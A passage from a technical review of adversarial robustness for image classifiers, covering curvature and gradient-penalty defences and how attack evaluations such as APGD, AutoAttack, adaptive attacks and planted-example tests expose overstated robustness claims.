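
Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a trained ResNet-18, a small image network, and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples generated by DeepFool. Starting from a trained network helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training. They then compared the Hessian before and after the extra epochs.

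For a CIFAR-10 picture, the Hessian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. But one can find its eigenvalues without writing it down, by computing its product with chosen vectors $z$:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian $H$, and rescaling it each time, turns it toward the direction of largest curvature. Each multiplication requires computing two gradients.

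The textbook definition of curvature lets the step $h$ shrink to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept $h$ finite because networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear. Each logit is an exactly linear function of the pixels within a piece, so it has no curvature there and bends only where pieces join. Suppose the loss has slope 1 up to a distance of 0.01 from the picture and slope 5 beyond that. With $h = 0.001$, the formula gives a curvature of 0. With $h = 0.02$, it gives (5 − 1)/0.02 = 200, which is more useful if the attacker's budget reaches past the join. However, the result depends on $h$, so curvatures from different step sizes are not comparable.

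Sorting the eigenvalues by size gives a curvature profile. Averaged over 100 test pictures, the ordinary network's profile had a few large eigenvalues and thousands near zero. The extra training shrank the large ones drastically. The same happened on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The gradient also lined up better with the direction of largest curvature. The average cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, whereas two random directions would give about 0.02.

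### How curvature brings errors closer

Take a correctly classified picture and two classes. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes (it changes at a loss of log 2, or 0.69). If the loss is quadratic, a change $r$ of length $\alpha$ raises it by $g^Tr + \tfrac12 r^THr$. The first term is at most $\|g\|\alpha$ and the second at most $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$, so a change that fools the classifier must satisfy

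$$\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2 \ge c$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change $r^*$:

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

With $\|g\| = c = 1$, the bound is 1 when the curvature is close to 0, 0.5 when it is 4, and 0.25 when it is 24. The slope at the picture is the same in all three cases, but the loss steepens sooner with more curvature.

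Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive an upper bound by moving along the direction of largest curvature. It has the same form as the lower bound, with $\|g\|$ replaced by the size of the gradient's component along that direction. For $\nu = 4$, the smallest change lies between 0.50 and 0.61 when the cosine between the gradient and that direction is 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 when the cosine is 0.90.

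The theorem applies to a quadratic approximation of the loss, and a real network's loss can depart from it within the budget. In the one-input example of distillation, the slope and the curvature at the picture are both zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The formula then sets no limit on the distance to the nearest error, although the label changes 0.10 away. (In 2018, Yu and colleagues derived a related second-order bound for the gap between the logits, which saturation does not flatten.) The comparison also holds $g$ and $c$ fixed, but training can change both along with the curvature.

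The result conflicts less than it seems to with the linear explanation, in which adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Low curvature helps only if the slope is also gentle, because when the loss is linear but steep, a single step fools the network.

### Robust networks are easier to attack well

When the loss is nearly straight, the first gradient already points close to the worst change, so more steps add little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one:

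| Network | One step | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The one-step attack misses many of the errors that the 20-step attack finds in the ordinary network. The fine-tuned network makes fewer errors under attack, and its error rates under the two attacks differ by only about four percentage points. This small gap does not prove that the network is robust, because a network that masked its gradient from all four attacks would also have a small gap.

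### CURE

These measurements leave open whether low curvature makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over normally distributed random vectors $z$, so one could penalise that average. But most random directions are nearly flat. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), instead sets $z$ to the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and adds a multiple of

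$$\big\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2$$

to the ordinary loss on clean pictures.

One-step adversarial training probes the same direction as CURE but penalizes only high loss at the point where the step lands. In the cubic example of one-step training, the loss falls from 0.5 at the picture to 0.1 at that point, so the training penalty is small. But the slope changes from 0.2 to −1.6, so CURE with a probe of the same length would add a penalty of 3.24.

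The length of the probe, $h$, therefore matters. The paper gives $h = 1.5$ with pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each pixel by only 0.03 on that scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the same $h$ moves each pixel by about 7/255, which is close to the attacker's budget. The 0-to-1 scale therefore seems more likely to be the intended one.

Twenty epochs of CURE on a finished network gave these results on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

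| Network and pictures | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovers most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on the loss of altered images. It needs two backward passes per batch, compared with around ten for strong adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest the remaining gap in robustness may come from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

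They checked for masking as well. On the wide network, PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA left it at 44.5%. The experiment is good evidence that shaping the loss causes robustness. It is weaker evidence that curvature in particular does, because a network can also lower the CURE penalty by making all its gradients smaller. (GradAlign rules this out.)

### Local linearity and a stronger test

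CURE compares gradients at two points. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked instead for the worst departure from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^T\nabla\ell(x)\,\big|$$

For every allowed $\delta$, it follows that

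$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^T\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

This bound follows from the triangle inequality and, unlike the curvature bound, needs no approximation. In the cubic example, the slope predicts a change of at most 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, so the loss can rise by at most 0.8; it actually rises by 0.4. In the distillation example, $\gamma$ would be 100 for a budget of 0.11, which reveals the danger that the slope and curvature at the picture do not show. However, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a real network. Qin and colleagues search for it with gradient steps, and a bad enough landscape could make that search fail too.

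Local linearity regularisation (LLR) is a training method that adds multiples of two penalties to the clean loss, $\gamma$ and the value of $|\delta^T\nabla\ell|$ at the point where the linear approximation fits worst. It needs fewer search steps than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced networks with $\gamma$ around 10 and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. LLR with two steps reached 44.50%, even when it penalised only $\gamma$.

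Qin and colleagues also retested earlier defences, including CURE. Their strongest attack, called multi-targeted, runs a separate attack toward each wrong class and succeeds if any of them does. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the attacks getting stronger from left to right:

| Network | Clean | 20-step attack | Untargeted, on logits | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published network | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
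| Adversarial training, published network | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES, retrained | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

CURE's accuracy was only two or three points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest, whereas better attacks had reduced accuracy to almost zero for most of the 2018 defences that masked gradients. But in both versions, CURE was less robust than adversarial training. The retrained networks used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and a better training schedule, which improved both methods.

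The retrained adversarial network's results are more suspicious. It ranked first under the 20-step attack but third under the multi-targeted one, where its accuracy was eight points lower. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients to some degree.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.00% accuracy and adversarial training kept 39.70%. LLR trained in 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. This comparison is weaker evidence because it used only 1,000 images and an untargeted attack, as attacking each of the 1,000 classes separately would have taken too much computation. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6% accuracy, and LLR was much less accurate on clean images.

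### Penalising the gradient itself

A simpler way to flatten the loss is to penalise the size of the input gradient. Researchers had tried this many times without coming close to adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results by using networks with smooth activation functions (the functions applied to each unit's output, such as ReLU). They minimised

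$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where $\sigma = 0.225$ converts the budget into the units in which the network receives its pixels. The quantity $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the rise in loss that the gradient predicts for a fast gradient sign step. One-step adversarial training uses the actual loss where the step lands, which the network can lower by bending the loss surface. The gradient penalty uses the prediction, so bending the surface farther out gains nothing. But a network could still satisfy it by making the slope vanish at the picture and return a little farther away, as in distillation.

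The threat model was the standard one for ImageNet on RobustBench, a white-box AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested smaller budgets. Both robust networks are Swin-B vision transformers that started from an ordinary pretrained network:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
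| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

(Other tables in the paper give the last figure as 56.16%.) The penalty therefore gave about 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took 63% as long per batch. Neither figure is comparable with CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

Most of the improvement came from smooth activations. A ReLU ResNet-50 trained with the penalty had 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack and 16.94% on clean images. With GELU, a smooth alternative, it had 30.00% and 60.34%. The choice of activation barely affected adversarial training, which reached 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GELU. Training with the penalty requires differentiating the gradient, but the gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, so following its derivative may not reduce the penalty.

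Several results are evidence against gradient masking in the Swin-B. PGD with 100 steps reduced its accuracy to 54%, and AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, reduced it only slightly further. Adversarial examples generated on the adversarially trained network left the Swin-B's accuracy at 63.59%, so attacks using its own gradient were more effective. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's white-box attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points.

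### When the values at the picture mislead

The two Swin-B networks had almost identical loss landscapes at the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient's Euclidean length averaged 0.31 for both, and that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue averaged 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. Yet the two networks' robust accuracies differ by more than four points. The gradient and curvature of the penalised network grow faster on the way from a clean image to an adversarial example. The average error of a linear approximation between random points across the whole perturbation budget was also about twice as large for the penalised network.

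Their data also include a small case of gradient masking in an undefended network. Ten-step PGD failed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on 0.25% of pictures. The gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged 0.030 on those pictures and 3,021 on the others. Judged by the gradient alone, the pictures where PGD failed look about 100,000 times safer than the rest, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those pictures.

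*Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) proposed a more demanding penalty, on the largest ℓ1 gradient norm anywhere within the budget rather than only at the picture itself. If that norm is at most $G$, the loss can't rise by more than $\varepsilon G$, so flatness over the whole region does imply robustness. As with $\gamma$, though, training has to search for the largest value and may miss it.

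Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried changing the gradient's direction without limiting its size. They trained a Swin-B so that the gradients of its logits resembled the image's edges, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.02%. An earlier version, which used the gradient's absolute values, met the training target with gradients whose sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, but the network was not robust.

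### A quadratic bound in the logits

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, kept the adversarial examples and changed the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its Hessian with respect to them never has an eigenvalue above ½. Writing $f$ for the logits, this gives

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \le L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^T\nabla_f L + \tfrac{1}{4}\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

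In the toy model from the start of the report, the attack moves the logits from (2.0, 1.6) to (1.6, 1.7). The right-hand side is 0.513 + 0.201 + 0.043 = 0.756, just above the true loss of 0.744.

You and Lee train on the right-hand side. Its last term penalises any large movement of the logits, including one that lowers the loss, so it discourages the misleading dips that one-step training can create. But the bound holds only for the particular $\delta$ used in training, not for the worst one. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack changed as follows:

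| Training attack | Usual loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with the best of several lengths (FGSM-CKPT) | 37.22% | 41.53% |
| One step after added noise (N-FGSM) | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| One step with GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% |
| One step from a random start | 43.34% | 38.48% |

The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller with the new loss. You and Lee attribute the exception in the last row to poor training examples, since smoothing the loss around them does not help. PGD also overestimated some of the gains. With GradAlign, the improvement was 3.1 points under 50-step PGD with ten restarts but only 1.6 under AutoAttack.

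On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported 39.60% for the gradient penalty and 42.05% for three-step adversarial training on a similar network. Ten-step adversarial training reached 48.33% in You and Lee's tests, so the penalty may trail adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by more than that 2.45-point gap.

### Curvature of the activation function

The curvature of a network's loss depends partly on its activation function. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this ingredient alone. One of their functions is

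$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

whose second derivative has a maximum of $\alpha/2$, at $x = 0$. They trained adversarially with many values of $\alpha$, and with two related families of functions, and tested with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, across three training methods, two network sizes and both CIFAR datasets. With a maximum of 7, the function above kept 54.79% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.37% for ReLU, whose kink has infinite curvature, and 51.69% for GELU, at 0.8.

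So less curvature is not always better. Yu, Su and Zhu argue that too little curvature in the activation function makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn. However, the maximum second derivative can't fully explain the results. ELU, another smooth function, has a maximum of 1.0, slightly higher than GELU's, but kept only 43.11%. Each setting also had only one training run. Yu, Su and Zhu explain the decline above 10 using the Hessian with respect to the weights, which they measured in normally trained networks, so their explanation doesn't show that the input landscape became smoother.

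### Flatness in the weight landscape

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. After 200 epochs, a ResNet-18 kept 84% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% on test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, found that this gap grew as the weight landscape became sharper. They generated new adversarial examples for each set of weights, and argue that earlier studies missed the link because they reused examples made for the original weights.

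Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. For each batch, it makes adversarial examples, moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the training update there, and applies that update to the original weights. AWP added about 8% to training time. Under AutoAttack, AWP raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

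These gains held up under a strong attack. They are evidence that a flatter weight landscape helps robustness generalise from training pictures to new ones, but they don't show that flatness makes a network robust. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the flattest network was not the most robust, because its training had stopped early and it was not very robust even on its training pictures. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a clear relationship between flatness and robust generalisation across many training methods. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that larger weight perturbations lower robustness, and that AWP helps mainly by preventing the decline in test robustness late in training.

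## How robustness came to be tested, 2019–2026

Several of the robustness gains from training for a flat loss shrank when testers replaced PGD with a stronger attack, even though such training does not aim to hide the gradient. A gradient attack can fail even on a network with no defence that hides the gradient, if the tester chooses a bad step size, too few steps or an unsuitable loss, or if the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

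Suppose the loss along one pixel peaks at 0.3 of the budget, and PGD takes steps of 0.2 of the budget. The attack moves from 0 to 0.2 to 0.4, then back to 0.2, and keeps stepping over the peak. Smaller steps would get closer to the peak, but the attack would need more of them and might stop at a minor peak on the way.

Stopping an attack too early can make a weak defence look robust. Ensemble diversity, a 2019 defence, trains several networks together to make different predictions about the incorrect classes. Its inventors tested it with 10 steps of PGD. When *Indicators of Attack Failure* used 100 steps, accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0%.

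### APGD and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to take these choices away from the tester. Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, computes

$$z_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\nabla f(x_k)\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

where $f$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ returns a point to the allowed region. (Under an ℓ∞ budget, the gradient's sign replaces the gradient.) The first line is an ordinary PGD step, and the second mixes in some of the previous move.

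The step size starts at twice the budget, enough to cross the whole region. The algorithm reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss has not improved since.

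After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best point found so far. In the one-pixel example, reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 is enough to reach the peak.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six settings of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on defences that mask gradients, where a huge fixed step worked best. The average gain was small, with an average robust accuracy of 54.84% under the best single PGD setting and 54.00% under APGD. Changing the loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

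The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and is positive when it is wrong. For example, if the logits are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/800, which is still −0.25 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore stays the same too, whereas multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the cross-entropy from 0.13 to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

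Carlini and Wagner's logit difference also avoids softmax saturation, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run once toward each of nine wrong classes.
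- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also toward nine classes.
- Square Attack, which needs no gradient, with 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 models without random components. For 48 of the models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. The exception was a network that Qin and colleagues had trained for local linearity and tested with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

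These are the robust accuracies of four of the CIFAR-10 networks, at 8/255 or 0.031:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Local linearity | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
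| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Each attack on its own can fail badly. The attack using cross-entropy loss found almost no errors in the neural level sets network (81.30% accuracy on clean pictures) because the softmax was saturated. FAB found none in the k-winners-take-all network. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack.

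Croce and Hein also tested six models with random components, three of them at two perturbation budgets, and again measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case. They averaged 20 gradients at each step (EOT), except on the three models where the randomness had little influence. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

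The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 59.53% accuracy at 8/255, about 16 points below the 75.28% that Bunzel gives for RobustBench's current leader. The leaderboard flags an entry if Square Attack finds more errors than the gradient attacks, one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and that its protection does not extend to other threat models.

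### Thirteen defences, thirteen attacks

A fixed set of attacks cannot take account of how a particular defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) therefore designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Nearly all the defences' inventors had tried an adaptive attack, but many had reused one that broke an earlier defence. All thirteen defences were much weaker than claimed. The successful attacks were simpler than the inventors' and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail.

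The k-winners-take-all defence (k-WTA) deliberately destroys the gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, 10% of them in the attacked version, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer keeps the two largest of three outputs, 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00. It passes on (3.00, 2.01, 0). If a tiny change to the picture raises the third output by 0.02, the layer passes on (3.00, 0, 2.02) instead. Just before the switch, the derivative with respect to the third output was zero, so backpropagation could not detect that a small increase would cause it. Many such switches break the loss into small plateaus with jumps between them.

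The defense's inventors reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training, using gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They then plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the next highest along a random direction, and saw it jump repeatedly within a change of only 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient was accurate between jumps, but the jumps were much closer together than the distance the attacker was allowed to move.

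Their final attack estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it sampled 20,000 points around the current image, in pairs on opposite sides, with a standard deviation of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. They describe this as a black-box attack, although their printed formula averages backpropagated gradients. This matters on plateaus, where averaged gradients can miss an increase in the loss that finite differences reveal.

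Adversarial training without k-WTA keeps over 40% accuracy at this budget, so adding k-WTA made the network less robust, as thermometer encoding had. AutoAttack measured 18.50% accuracy for a k-WTA network, which was low enough to discredit the original claim but still much higher than the network's true accuracy under attack.

Another of the thirteen shows why the attacker's objective may need to change. This defence adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the logits shift too much in a suspicious direction. PGD's examples gave themselves away by being too confident, and Carlini and Wagner's by lying too close to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture $x_t$ from another class and minimised

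$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered picture $x'$ had the logits of a normal one. The detector caught 17% of these examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If so, the quality of a test depends on the tester's skill, and readers need a way to check that the attack worked.

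### Signs that an attack has failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six automatic checks, each with a usual repair:

| Failure | How to detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that is not one | Return the best picture found |
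| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or a different step size |
| Attack on the wrong model | The picture fools the model the attacker differentiated, but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The third failure is a programming error, which the paper found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

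Each result below is the accuracy on 100 test pictures. The last column gives the accuracy after repairs based on the indicators:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
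| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The DLR loss solves the problem of distillation but did badly on the last two defences. Deep neural rejection gives almost equal scores to every class when a picture is unlike its training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes extremely small and the loss saturates. A 100-step PGD attack triggers none of the indicators on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

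The paper also reports APGD attacks on six recent robust models, most of them from RobustBench. Even with no limit on how much it could change a picture, the attack failed on at least 2 of 10 pictures for every model, and the paper calls all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the check shows that the search can get stuck somewhere, but not that it misses errors within 8/255 of the picture. A lack of warnings from the indicators is also weak evidence that an evaluation is reliable, since they cover only known kinds of failure, as the paper acknowledges.

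### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that has a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a problem from the defended network itself:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget around a test picture, and one or more points at its edge.
2. Pass the picture and all these points through every layer of the network except the last.
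3. Train a new last layer that gives the picture and the inner points one label and the edge points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Rescale the new logits to the range of the original ones, so that any saturation remains.
5. Run the original attack on this two-class network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should find one. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of pictures. If a random search with about the same number of tries also succeeds, the problem was too easy. The tester can make it harder by moving the new boundary closer to the edge points, which leaves fewer solutions.

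Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken most of these defences, but one by Sarkar and colleagues remained unbroken, with a reported accuracy of 60.15%. The original evaluation of this defence found the planted example only 4% of the time because of a bug. The code kept updating the network's normalisation statistics during the attack, so the network changed while the attack was following its gradient. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

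The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The two-class network makes no mistakes on clean pictures, so the test could not expose this flaw. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

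Defences that use a detector need two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first version, and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one version.

A good evaluation must pass the test, but passing does not prove robustness, since real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also scored below 95%.

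### Rounding errors after distillation

Rounding errors continued to ruin evaluations long after defensive distillation. One of the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study used error-correcting codes to combine several networks. Its implementation computed the loss by applying a sigmoid to each network's output, then a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and almost 40% at 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. Removing the unnecessary functions and using Carlini and Wagner's loss reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. Attacking toward each wrong class from five random starts, and counting a success at any step, reduced it to below 5%.

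The ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* have no defence, but their task, deciding whether a voter has marked a bubble, is so easy that they become extremely confident. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and empty bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero on all 1,000 test images of such bubbles.

In one example from another test set, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 gives the less likely class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which the software returned as zero. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can store a number that small, though with reduced precision, so the software or hardware probably rounds such numbers to zero for speed.

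The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so the study used only its numerator, the logit difference. At a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the whole picture, the ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but fell to 0% with the logit difference. At 8/255, it kept 100% accuracy under both losses, so it may well have been robust to small changes while its gradient was useless. By contrast, a ResNet-20 whose training data included ambiguous marks had an accuracy at 4/255 of 16.8% with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit difference.

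Rounding can distort a gradient well before it becomes zero. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

$$(p_1 - 1)\nabla_x z_1 + p_2\nabla_x z_2$$

where class 1 is the true one. Once the logit gap exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic stores $p_1$ as exactly 1, so the first term disappears, but $p_2$ is still a small positive number. The attack then tries to raise the wrong class's logit and no longer tries to lower the true one's.

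Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the scaling of the logits that limits such errors best. They multiply all logits by $c = t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits and the attacker chooses $t$. If rounding adds an error of at most $r$, the relative error in the most important part of the gradient is at most

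$$\frac{r}{c\,(1 - p_1)\,\|\nabla_x(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1})\|}$$

where $p_1$ is the top class's probability after scaling. The best $t$ makes $c(1-p_1)$ as large as possible. With two classes, this quantity is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{t}{1+e^t}$$

and it peaks at $t \approx 1.28$, where the second factor is 0.28. Leaving a gap of 20 unscaled means $t = 20$, where the factor is 0.00000004. Scaling therefore makes the bound on the error almost seven million times smaller. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so the attack recalculates it at every step.

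On the neural level sets network, this lowered accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 79.12% to 40.12%. Carlini and Wagner's loss did just as well, at 40.07%. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the new loss usually lowered accuracy by one to three points more than cross-entropy did. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage to smaller rounding errors, but something else seems to contribute. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 46.05% with cross-entropy, 45.08% with the new loss and 47.02% with Carlini and Wagner's, which avoids the exponentials that cause the rounding problem. If rounding were the main reason for the gain there, Carlini and Wagner's loss should have beaten cross-entropy. Recalculating $t$ at each step instead of fixing it at 1 also made little difference, never more than 0.2 points.

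### Standards for attacks

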